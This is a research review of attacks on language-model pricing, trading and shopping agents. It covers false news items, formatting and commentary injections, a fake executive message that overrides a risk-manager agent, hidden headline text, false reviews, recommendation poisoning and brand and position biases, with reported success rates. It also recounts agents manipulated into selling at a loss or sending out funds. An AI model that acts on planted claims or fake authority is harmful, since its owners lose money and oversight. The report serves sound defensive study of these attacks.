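Training agents in a simulator keeps live rivals from influencing their early learning, but attackers can target the simulator itself. In *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm*, Patel (2021) examined a prototype market where household software would trade electricity. Its developers planned to train the agents in simulation first, because learning by trial and error in the live market would lose customers money. Patel lists the simulator and public software libraries among the points an attacker could target, but reports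 no real attacks.

### Language-model pricing agents

Language-model agents can also set prices, and may be good at exploiting older algorithms. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) tested them against standard learners and found that the agents adapt quickly. The agents keep written notes on past prices and can form a theory of how an opponent will respond, which an algorithm that only tallies rewards cannot do.

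But the way someone presents information can also influence these agents. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, simulated markets in which two or three competing firms let language models set their prices for 300 rounds. The attacker could edit some of the market information a rival's agent read, but not the agent's instructions or model. The edits changed the format of competitors' prices (for example, from dollars to cents), changed the order of the firms, or added a sentence of commentary, such as a remark that demand was weakening. None of the edits contained instructions on what to charge, and the commentary was irrelevant because demand in the simulation never changed and the agent already had the figures for it.

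Lee and Park measured the results with an index of the firms' average profit, where 0 is the normal competitive level and 1 is what a monopoly would earn. Under their demand formula, about −1.95 means zero profit. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the index by more than 0.5. The table shows the effect of a pessimistic sentence about demand in two-firm markets.

| Model | Index without attack | Index with the sentence |
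|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.19 | −3.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 |

The Gemma result is equivalent to both firms charging about 57 cents for a product that costs $1 to make. Neutral sentences had much smaller effects, so the content of the commentary mattered more than the extra text. The effect did not consistently shrink as models got larger. Within the Qwen family, it was greater at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and smaller at 32 and 72 billion.

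The evidence for the formatting attacks is weaker. Changing the number format raised Llama-3.1 8B's index by 1.28 on average. But without any attack, the model's index was −1.19 in one of Lee and Park's experiments and 0.79 in another, a larger difference than the formatting effect. The gloomy sentence pushed the index below −3 in both experiments.

It's also unclear why a rival would use the gloomy sentence. In markets with two firms, the other firm's price moved 83 to 99 percent as far as the target's, so the attacker would end up in the same price war. The index averages all the firms' profits, so it doesn't show whether the attacker gained. Customers would benefit from the low prices, at least at first. An attacker might hope to drive the target out of business, but the simulation didn't test this. An edit that made a rival raise its prices would be more useful to an attacker.

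Deleting the commentary removed most of the damage, though in a real market it would also remove accurate news about demand. Forbidding prices below cost was less effective and left profits close to zero. Lee and Park suggest that an attacker could get in through a company that formats price data or supplies market commentary, but they have no evidence that anyone has done so.

Customers can also influence a language model just by talking to it. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that a model's price recommendations can be very sensitive to ordinary pressure in conversation, even when they are confident and well argued.

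The best-known real case is a small shop run by a version of Claude in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Employees talked it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). It also offered a 25 percent employee discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. After one of them questioned this, it announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days, Anthropic reported. The employees were partly playing, and the sums were small, but they could get a lower price simply by asking, without a long campaign of false refusals. The shop became profitable in a second phase with newer models and better tools, although manipulation remained a problem, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

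## False news and language-model trading agents

Anyone who publishes a post may influence a trading agent that reads the news, without contacting it. That makes the agent easier to reach than Anthropic's AI-run shop, where employees had to chat with the AI to talk it into discounts. A false report that misleads a trading agent is input manipulation, so its effect ends when the report leaves the feed, unless the agent saves it in memory.

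### From a post to an order

Suppose someone posts on a social network that investigators have arrested the chief executive of a small manufacturer. A news service collects posts that mention the company and passes on the top few each day, usually without checking their accuracy. The agent's software copies those items into the model's input, along with the share price, indicators calculated from past prices, and the agent's current holding and cash. In a fixed format, the model returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares and a short reason. The software turns this reply into an order and sends it to the broker.

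Every step works as designed, but no step establishes whether the arrest happened. The model follows its owner's instruction to take news into account, and an arrest is the kind of news the owner had in mind. An attacker could instead use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the model reads, such as an order to ignore its rules and sell. Those instructions conflict with the owner's, which gives the model a reason to reject them. The arrest report contains no such instructions, and yesterday's prices can't contradict an event that supposedly happened overnight.

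### False facts and false instructions

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compares the two kinds of attack in about 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks, including Apple, Amazon and Exxon Mobil. Its reference agent is 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The agent follows trends, leaning towards buying when a stock's price is above its 20-day and 50-day averages and towards selling when it is below both. Wang and Saxena chose a small model because news loses its trading value within minutes and retail customers want each decision to cost almost nothing.

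The attacker in the study can only post text in public and knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions. Wang and Saxena wrote the false texts in advance and didn't adjust them to the agent's replies. They first recorded what the agent decided on ordinary news, with the model's randomness turned off. Then they added one false item and ran the agent ten times with slight randomness. They counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. In 150 runs with the same randomness but no false item, the decision never changed, so chance doesn't explain the results. About 95 percent of the successful attacks changed the action itself.

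| Text added to the agent's news | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79.1% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claim that opinion about the stock has shifted | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| All false instructions | 13.8% |

False instructions that claimed special authority were the most successful type, changing 22.8 percent of decisions. Another type was designed to make the agent misuse tools, but it could not work as intended because the agent had no tools. Excluding that type, false instructions changed an average of 16.2 percent of decisions.

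Information and instruction overlap more than the table suggests. The "one-sided selection" texts included an instruction to decide on the listed evidence alone, and the published examples of three other types end with a trading conclusion. The texts in the top row only reported events. Two of them, about a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs.

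The number of decisions also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The main comparison used a single trading day, and a follow-up on types of event used the next. Together they account for 7,740 of the roughly 10,000 decisions, so most of the decisions are repeated tests of the same 15 stocks on two days.

In the follow-up, the agent reacted most to news about regulators (67 percent of decisions changed) and least to vague talk about a stock's prospects (26 percent). In 87 percent of the successful cases, the agent did what the attacker intended. In most of the others, it dropped a planned purchase after bad news.

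Wang and Saxena surrounded one false item with up to 240 other headlines, and the agent's decision still changed every time. Those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim. False reports had much less effect when they named a different company, changing the decision only 7 percent of the time.

### Wording that makes a report credible

The arrest report changed every decision in its original form, but none once Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing. Adding a hedge, such as saying the reports were unconfirmed, cut the success rate of such texts by 60 to 80 percent, while their length made little difference.

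Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to outward signs of credibility rather than evidence it could verify. It is sensible to want a named source before acting on a report of an arrest, but an attacker can name one as easily as a reporter can. Genuine breaking news has the same features, so filtering out reports with those features would also make the agent miss real events.

The evidence for this is thin. Each text had five runs on one stock, so the fall from 100 to 0 percent is a fall from five runs to none. One phrase that Wang and Saxena treat as a source mentions a trading halt, which is a further claim about the market, so removing it changed the report's content. Results for other systems also differ. Wang and Saxena cite an experiment by Lu and Zhang in which planted articles shifted a model's forecasts by the same amount whichever publisher they were attributed to. Ren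 and colleagues describe a study, *Fin-Bias*, in which models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even when it was fake.

### What the agent was about to do

On the day of the main test, the agent planned to buy five of the stocks and leave the other ten alone. The invented indicator panel changed 91 percent of the decisions to do nothing but only 12 percent of the planned purchases. Wang and Saxena explain that the panel could give the agent a reason to trade when it had none, but could not counter real indicators that already supported a purchase. The way they count success probably also contributes, because their published example of a panel gives reasons to buy, which can hardly change a decision to buy.

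Specific false events worked in both situations. They changed every planned purchase and 69 percent of the decisions to do nothing.

The same counting rule explains some odd results. False reports of good earnings changed 71 percent of decisions, while false reports of bad earnings changed only 22 percent. An agent that owns no shares has nothing to sell, so its decision often stays at "hold" after bad news. When the agent already owned a stock, the attacks changed no decisions, but only because it was going to sell anyway.

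Success rates also ranged from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon. This difference reflects the day more than the companies. On another date, the agent planned to buy Amazon shares instead of leaving them alone.

On average, false reports changed the agent's decision 70 percent of the time when it was told to trade aggressively, and 28 percent of the time when it was told to trade only if very confident. The cautious agent ignored every false report about the three stocks it would have left alone, but changed its mind 70 percent of the time about the two it planned to buy.

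### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on two more capable OpenAI models, with five stocks and three runs each.

| Text added | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific false event (two texts) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| A claim that opinion has shifted | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| An invented indicator panel | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
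| Average of all five texts | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-4o rejected the invented panel because it contradicted the real indicators in the same input, but nothing in the input contradicted the report of an arrest. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, ignored the false events for the two stocks it would not have traded anyway. For the other three, the false events changed its decision in anywhere from a third to all of the runs. The table covers only five stocks, so small differences in it mean little.

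In all of these tests, and in the main comparison, a marker labelled the false item as adversarial. Wang and Saxena then placed the same kind of item at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline, using 12 texts that had worked well on GPT-4o-mini. Without the label, the success rate rose from 0 to 46 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 34 to 60 percent against GPT-4o-mini. False items changed about 70 percent of decisions by GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with or without the label. A test with labelled attacks can therefore make a cautious model look immune, and the 62 percent in the main comparison may be too low for unlabelled attacks.

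None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026. A model that reasons better can catch a report that contradicts itself or the figures beside it, but it cannot tell from a plausible sentence alone whether an arrest took place. An agent that looked for a second report before trading might do much better, but the reference agent had no tools to look for one.

### Five other experiments

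Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, used subtler falsehoods. Their program rewrites real news, for example by changing a figure, reversing the direction of a price move or inventing a new cause. It keeps a rewrite only if the text stays close to the original and a detector doesn't flag it. After each round, it more often uses the kinds of change that altered the agent's decisions before. The program can also add a bias such as overconfidence to the agent's own instructions, which an attacker who can only post couldn't do. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in spring 2023, it changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67 percent), or 14 when it couldn't alter the instructions.

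In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered real headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text that a human reader wouldn't notice. Their trading system combined a price forecast with a language model's score of the news. According to Ren and colleagues, altering one day's headlines lowered the annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 points in the worst case.

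In their month-long TradeTrap experiments, Yan and colleagues also replaced real news with false news. The agent that chose its own steps earned 7.81 percent without news, 11.59 percent with real news and 5.26 percent with false news. Both kinds of news led it to put up to four-fifths of its money in one stock. The agent with a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.83 percent with false news and never put more than a fifth of its money in one stock. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to the agent's clean result, but their comparison doesn't list that result, so it is unclear how much the false news reduced its return.

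The other two experiments tested teams of agents. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a team of analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, all run on GPT-4.1 models. The team traded Bitcoin and four large technology-related stocks over 61 days in early 2026, after the models' training data ended. When the aim was to make the team sell, replacing 10 percent of the news articles with false ones changed 21.8 percent of the changeable decisions to "sell". When the aim was to make it buy, the same share of false articles changed 19.1 percent to "buy", and raising that share to 80 percent increased this figure only to 30.6 percent.

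Hidden instructions in Reddit posts worked slightly better against this team (29.8 percent) than false news did (24.0 percent), although chance could explain the difference. Wang and Saxena's finding that false facts work far better than false instructions may therefore not hold for every agent.

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, had a program write uniformly negative social-media posts about Apple. They used prices from November 2021 and varied the share of these posts in what the agents read from 15 to 75 percent. They measured changes in forecasts and returns but didn't count how many decisions changed.

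| Study | What the attacker could change | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One item in the news feed | Any change in the action or number of shares | 62% of decisions |
| Liu and colleagues | News every day, and the agent's instructions | Any change in the action | 26.67% of decisions |
| Na and colleagues | 10% of news articles | Changes to the attacker's chosen action, where the agent would have done something else | 19.1–21.8% of those decisions |
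| Rizvani and colleagues | One day's headlines | Annual return | 3.67 points lower on average, 17.70 at most |
| Yan and colleagues | A month of news and posts | One month's return | 5.26% instead of 11.59% |
| Sua and colleagues | 15–75% of social-media posts | One month's return for the standard team | 0.6–4.4 points lower |

Ranking these systems by their results would be a mistake, because even the three results reported as percentages of decisions measure different things. Suppose an agent would normally buy on 40 days out of 100. A campaign meant to make it buy turns 12 of the other 60 decisions into purchases and changes another 18 from "hold" to "sell". If any change counts as a success, the success rate is 30 out of 100, or 30 percent. Na and colleagues' definition counts only the 12 new purchases out of the 60 decisions that were not already purchases, which gives 20 percent.

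### Price history as a check on news

Liu and colleagues also gave their agent a summary of the previous 30 days of Bitcoin prices, along with similar past periods and what happened after them. The agent could then detect when a report of panic conflicted with calm prices. With this summary, the attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16.

This doesn't show that the agent became better at judging false news. With the price summary, false items made up 42 percent of the news the agent retrieved, down from 69 percent, so it may simply have read fewer of them. The difference of five decisions is also small.

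A more basic problem is that genuine surprises also conflict with recent prices, so an agent that trusts the price history over the news will react slowly to a real arrest. The check also depends on an accurate price feed. Yan and colleagues tested a compromised data connection that delivered false prices and matching false posts. In one run, the agent bought during the fake crash and sold everything during the fake recovery a day later.

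### When a team of agents filters a false report

A team of agents can weaken the effect of a false report if some of them rely on other information and the team compares their views. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements of agents, each ending with the same trader. In tests on eight stocks, one representative text of each type changed 75 percent of the single agent's decisions.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
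|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, which advises the trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then the trader decides | 74% |

The aggregator compared the false claim with the other analysts' views and the real indicators, then gave the trader a hedged summary. The debaters repeated the claim to one another until they seemed to the trader to agree. The claim appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, so the arrangements that resisted it did so because the trader decided not to act on it.

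Wang and Saxena checked whether the aggregator's team did well only because it seldom traded. They measured each team against its own normal decisions, and the rate was still about 10 percent for the aggregator's team but rose to 84 percent for the debating team. However, the aggregator's team traded only one of the eight stocks on ordinary news. The test also didn't include a true report of an arrest, so a team that dismissed all startling news would have scored just as well.

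Sua and colleagues also found that hostile posts hurt a single agent more than a team. When 15 percent of posts were hostile, the single agent's monthly return fell by 5.2 points and the standard team's by 0.6 points. Besides its social-media analyst, the team had two analysts who read news and company accounts that the attacker couldn't change, so its coordinator's forecasts shifted only about half as far as the social-media analyst's.

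Using several agents was not enough by itself. When Sua and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5, a small open model, and 75 percent hostile posts, the standard team lost 6.1 points and the single agent lost 4.7. Two other designs lost no more than 1.3 points with either model at any level of attack. One had separate agents argue the positive and negative cases, and the other compared the sources in pairs. All of these results come from one stock, Apple, in one month. If Apple had fallen sharply that month, the same hostile posts could have saved the agents money.

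Majority voting only sometimes protects a team of analysts from false news. If a false report makes one of three analysts vote to buy, the other two can outvote it by voting to hold, but if either already wanted to buy, the false vote completes a majority. In Na and colleagues' tests of voting with GPT-4.1, false news produced a "sell" decision in only 0.7 percent of the cases where it could have, but a "buy" decision in 44.2 percent. On 44.6 percent of the days when the attacker could have changed the outcome to "buy", at least one unaffected analyst was already voting to buy. When Na and colleagues misled two of the three analysts, the rate of "buy" decisions rose to 68.7 percent.

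Letting analysts revise their reports after reading one another's had mixed effects. With GPT-4.1, this arrangement was the best at resisting false news meant to prompt buying. With a Qwen model, it was the worst of four arrangements at resisting false news meant to prompt selling, apparently because the analysts adopted the false claim from each other.

### A corrupted final decision-maker

Na and colleagues also attacked agents inside the team directly. In the most damaging case, they gave the risk manager a fake message in which a senior executive suspended the usual risk rules and pressed for a particular trade. The risk manager, which made the final decision, chose the attacker's action on 95.5 percent of the changeable days when the target was "sell" and 98.9 percent when it was "buy".

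The earlier checks could not help because they only advise the last agent, which can place an order that disregards three accurate analyst reports and a sound debate. By contrast, when Na and colleagues rewrote the trader's instructions to reverse its decisions, the attack succeeded only 14 to 18 percent of the time. The risk manager acts right after the trader and may have corrected many of the trader's proposals.

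The attacks differed, so these figures don't measure how vulnerable each role is. The attacker also needs access to what one agent inside the system receives, so a false news report could not do this on its own. Still, the result shows the danger of having the same agent enforce the risk limits and make the final decision, as in this team. Corrupting that agent removed both protections at once.

### Why changed decisions do not track losses

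Na and colleagues estimated the cost of each changed decision by rerunning the whole quarter with only that day's decision replaced. The portfolio started with $100,000 and was always fully invested in one asset or fully in cash.

| Attack | Success rate | Average change in final value per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| False message to the risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 |
| A researcher who argues for the attacker's side | 47.6% | −$60 |
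| Hidden instructions in posts | 26.9% | −$30 |
| False news articles | 20.5% | +$4 |
| Reversed instructions for the trader | 15.9% | +$40 |

For the first four attacks, the typical successful change had no effect on the final value. A new decision often leaves the account as it was, because an agent with no shares can't sell and one with no cash can't buy. When the account does change, the false report is usually unrelated to the next price move. An agent that puts $16,000 into a stock equally likely to rise or fall by 2 percent gains or loses $320, which averages to zero before trading costs.

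A longer campaign of false news can even leave the victim richer. Wang and Saxena ran their agent for two months on each of six stocks, with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money. When it received false good news every day, it ended with $1,309 more on average than with ordinary news, largely because Micron's shares rose. But the account's largest fall from its peak was also 7.9 percentage points deeper on average, so the owner took more risk without choosing to. False reports of an arrest cost the agent $309 on average, mostly by keeping it out of shares that rose.

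Liu and colleagues' results are similar. Their attack reduced the agent's two-month return only slightly, from 23.50 to 22.27 percent. Three other attacks, which changed fewer decisions, raised the return to between 39.86 and 52.73 percent.

The clearest financial harm in these experiments is that the agent loses an advantage it would otherwise have had. With clean data, Na and colleagues' voting team beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.27 percentage points over the quarter. With continuous false news that favoured buying, the margin fell to 0.27 points. Other team structures lost between 3 and 5 points.

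None of these studies measured the attacker's profit. To profit, the attacker has to trade before the agent does, and a single agent's order barely moves a large company's share price. Wang and Saxena estimate the price effect at $5 to $20 for each misled agent, even in a thinly traded stock. But Ren and colleagues cite a simulation in which a trading program that could also post on a social network learned to mislead another trader who followed opinion there, and raised its own profit by about 50 percent.

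### From simulations to real accounts

All six studies replayed past prices, so the agents' orders never moved the market. Two of them, by Na and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, also left out trading costs. Five of the six covered short periods, from a day or two in Wang and Saxena's main tests to a quarter in Na and colleagues' study. These are serious problems for any estimate of money lost, but they matter less for the finding that false news changes decisions, which doesn't depend on later prices.

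A fair objection to Wang and Saxena's 62 percent success rate is that it counts any change of action as a success. Na and colleagues counted only changes to the attacker's chosen action and still found a success rate of about 20 percent, with a stronger model and a team of agents.

A bigger difference between these tests and real trading is that Wang and Saxena put the false item straight into the agent's input, whereas a real post has to get through the news service first. If the service passed on one such post in 20, a 62 percent success rate would fall to about 3 percent per post. Sua and colleagues likewise assumed that the hostile posts had already reached the agents. A low success rate per post reduces the threat but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can post many times at almost no cost.

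Real agents have lost large sums, but none of the known cases involved trading on a false report. Na and colleagues cite two. In March 2025, an intruder got into the control panel of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent, and used false instructions to make it send out about $100,000 in ether. In 2026, an agent belonging to an OpenAI employee accidentally sent $442,000 to a stranger who had asked for money.

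None of the six studies documents a real loss from such a trade. A loss like this would be hard to recognise, because the account's records would show that the agent read some news and traded on it, as its owner had asked.

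## How agents come to favour particular companies and sellers

A standing preference for a company or seller can influence every decision an agent makes, even when all the information it receives is true, whereas a false news report is usually aimed at one decision. The preference can come from training data that covers some companies far more than others. It can also come from the favoured company, through false reviews or text written for AI systems, or from the business that built or hosts the agent and earns money from its choices.

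### The name-swap test

Preferring a known brand is not always a mistake. Its maker has a reputation to protect and is more likely to honour a guarantee. Favour is unjustified when a name changes the choice by more than the real differences between the companies warrant. The basic test is to change only the name:

name effect = share of trials won under name A − share won under name B

Suppose an agent buys a kettle in 70 of 100 trials when it carries a famous brand name and in 40 of 100 when it carries an unknown one, with the same price, rating and description. The famous name raises the purchase rate by 30 percentage points. Judging how much of that difference the brand deserves would require evidence from outside the test, such as repair and return rates.

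*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' scores for financial texts about Japanese companies with and without the company's name, and found that the name affected the scores.

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested which skincare products language models recommend. Each set of ten products had one from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from invented brands, all with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. Random choice would have picked it about 67 times.

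The brand name mostly worked as a tiebreaker. An invented brand won 64 percent of comparisons in which its rating was 0.1 stars higher. Chu and Hou estimate that a 7.3 percent discount would be enough for an invented brand to win half the time. When products are otherwise equal, favouring the known brand does buyers almost no harm, but an unknown seller can lose every sale.

The average combines very different results from individual models. When the invented brand had the extra 0.1 stars, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92 percent of the time, but Claude Sonnet chose it only 22 percent of the time. Larger rating advantages never raised Claude's rate above 42.5 percent, so a buyer using Claude usually ended up with the lower-rated product.

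### Investment preferences under balanced evidence

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, looked for preferences among 427 large American stocks. A separate model wrote invented arguments for buying and selling each stock, and each argument predicted a 5 percent price move. The researchers gave six models equal numbers of both kinds in random order and asked for a decision to buy or sell, ten times per stock. They then calculated:

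preference score = |buys − sells| / 10

Nine buys and one sell give a score of 0.8. A model that decided by tossing a coin would average about 0.25, because ten tosses rarely split evenly.

| Model | Lowest-scoring sector | Highest-scoring sector | Largest quarter of companies | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Consumer defensive, 0.75 | Energy, 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Basic materials, 0.63 | Technology, 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
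| Qwen3-235B | Consumer cyclical, 0.41 | Utilities, 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | Communication services, 0.34 | Energy, 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Lee and colleagues' score measures how one-sided a model's buy and sell decisions are, but not which side it favours, so it can't support their conclusion that most models prefer large companies. A model that always sold energy shares would get the highest possible score for energy. The results do show that several models made more one-sided decisions about the largest companies, probably because their training data contained more about them. The sector differences are less certain because the researchers chose each model's highest and lowest of 11 sectors after seeing the scores and then compared them, which makes chance differences look significant.

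*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) provides better evidence of which way models lean. It found that seven models consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple shares. An existing leaning can also help an attacker. The trading team that Na and colleagues attacked already bought more often than it sold. A corrupted researcher persuaded it to buy on 53.3 percent of the days when buying would change its decision, but to sell on only 41.9 percent of the days when selling would.

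Lee and colleagues also tested whether models would give up a preference. The models nearly always did when all the evidence opposed it. When two arguments supported it and three opposed it, they changed their decisions much less often, and the models with the highest preference scores changed theirs least. In a related test of investment styles, most models reversed their decision less than 60 percent of the time, even though the opposing arguments predicted a 15 percent move and the supporting ones 5 percent. The researchers point out that a reasoning model could simply compare the numbers, so the test may be of little use for judging newer models.

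### Missing news about foreign companies

Uneven training data can make a model misjudge a whole country's companies. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compares six-month forecasts from the American model ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 for 4,978 companies listed in mainland China. ChatGPT's share-price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap of about 12.5 percent of the average actual price. ChatGPT's errors were also 12 percent larger for prices and 68 percent larger for earnings.

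The likely cause is news missing from ChatGPT's training data. Its forecasts were most overoptimistic for companies whose bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media. When the missing news was good, ChatGPT's forecasts were lower than DeepSeek's. The gap between the models was smaller for companies also listed in the United States, which publish more in English. It disappeared when the researchers gave both models summaries of two years of Chinese news.

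Cao and colleagues also asked about invented companies with Chinese-sounding names and found no gap, so ChatGPT wasn't reacting to the names themselves. An investor can't fix this bias by taking a set percentage off every forecast, because its direction depends on which news is missing. Supplying local news worked for all the companies.

### What influences a shopping agent

Shopping experiments can measure an agent's preferences in money. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and asked three models to buy something suitable for a typical person. The table shows how much a seller could raise the price after each change without losing sales.

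| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |
| Double the number of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Position is the clearest unjustified influence, since the shop assigned it at random. The badges were random too, but on a real site a badge may reflect sales or quality, so agents have some reason to trust it. A "Sponsored" label instead reduced a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent.

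Within a row, GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude the middle two. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could suddenly lose sales without changing anything. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents also exchanged messages with simulated restaurants and contractors. The stronger models showed little preference for a position in the search results, but every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case the first offer won 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. Such an agent rewards sellers for answering quickly, even if a better offer would have arrived a moment later.

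Counting how often an agent chooses a product can exaggerate the influence of the product's wording. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of closely matched products and added a sentence to one description. Because of this problem with counting, they also raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chose it only half the time. GPT-4o chose headphones with "Only a few left in stock" 95 percent of the time at equal prices, but a price increase of 1.6 percent cancelled the effect.

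| Sentence added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few are left | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| It is the seller's best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the rival's text: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

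The last row is the strongest evidence of unjustified favour, because both sentences state the same fact. For GPT-4o, the better wording had a larger effect than an expert recommendation.

A model may also accept a high premium because price has little effect on its choices. One small model, Nova Micro, kept choosing some of the promoted headphones at more than twice the price, but it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 percent of the time when their prices differed by 10 percent. The full study ran 113,472 trials on only 12 product pairs, so the ranking of the sentences is more reliable than the exact percentages. None of these shopping experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

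### How a preference strengthens itself

A small preference can grow if one agent's purchases produce the reviews that later agents read. Suppose two equally good products start with the same number of reviews, and agents choose A over B by 60 to 40 because they know its name. If the same share of buyers leaves a review, A soon has 1.5 times as many new reviews. Allouah and colleagues estimate how review counts affect each model's choices, and for GPT-4.1 their figures imply:

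sales of A / sales of B = 1.5 × (reviews of A / reviews of B)^0.74

A review ratio of 1.5 raises A's share of sales to 67 percent, which widens the gap in reviews again. A's share levels off at about 83 percent, where the ratio of sales equals the ratio of reviews. For Claude Sonnet 4, which responds less to review counts, the same calculation ends at 67 percent. Both calculations use honest reviews and equally good products. They also assume that agents make all the purchases and that nothing else changes, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't forecast a real market.

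Training data can create a slower loop, because websites cover products that sell well and later models learn from those websites. For investments, there is some evidence for each half of such a loop. The *Fin-Bias* (2026) results mentioned earlier show that models tend to copy analysts' ratings. The other half is models' influence on analysts. Cao and colleagues found that, around ChatGPT's release, American analysts became slightly more optimistic about Chinese companies than analysts in China did, mainly where the gaps in news coverage were largest. They caution that their data can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. No one has yet shown that the two halves form a loop.

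### False reviews and invented users

A seller can start the same process with false reviews. Raising an average rating from 4.3 to 4.4 takes 17 false five-star reviews if the product has 100 reviews, but 834 if it has 5,000, so new products are much easier to promote this way. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, an extra 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of being selected from 10 percent to 20.3 percent with GPT-4.1, and to about 15 or 16 percent with the other two models. The researchers changed the displayed rating directly, so these figures apply only to false reviews that get past the shop's checks.

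Bansal and colleagues put false awards and invented customer praise in some sellers' own descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to those sellers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected.

Fake accounts can raise a product's rank without writing anything. Suppose a shop ranks the accessories it recommends with a kettle by how many of the kettle's viewers also viewed them. Filter A has 50 such viewers and filter B has 30. If B's seller creates 25 accounts that each view the kettle and filter B, B's count rises to 55 and it moves above A. This is data poisoning of the shop's recommendation software. The shopping agent's model doesn't change, but an agent that favours the top-ranked product becomes more likely to buy B.

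### Product text written for models

Writing web pages and product descriptions to appeal to AI models is called generative engine optimisation, and much of it is honest. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description in each category, using competitors' sales figures but without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini.

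False claims can influence agents more. When Chu and Hou added an invented clinical trial or similar evidence to an unknown brand's description, the brand beat a known one 73 percent of the time, up from about 4 percent. Warnings of limited stock succeeded only 12 percent of the time. Making the evidence claims more extreme raised the success rate from 69 to 92.5 percent with GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 55 to 8.8 percent with Claude Sonnet.

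The advantage a brand gains from invented evidence depends on competitors not copying it. When one of nine unknown brands used invented evidence, the known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100 to 19.8 percent. When all nine used it, the known brand's share recovered to 93.8 percent, because the claims no longer set any brand apart.

Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but their figures don't quite fit. The unknown brands got no recommendations when all of them held back, and about 0.7 percent each when all made false claims, so they gained slightly unless the text was expensive to produce. A brand that held back while the others made false claims also got nothing, so it was no worse off than if all had held back. The buyers were worse off, since they had to choose among products with invented evidence.

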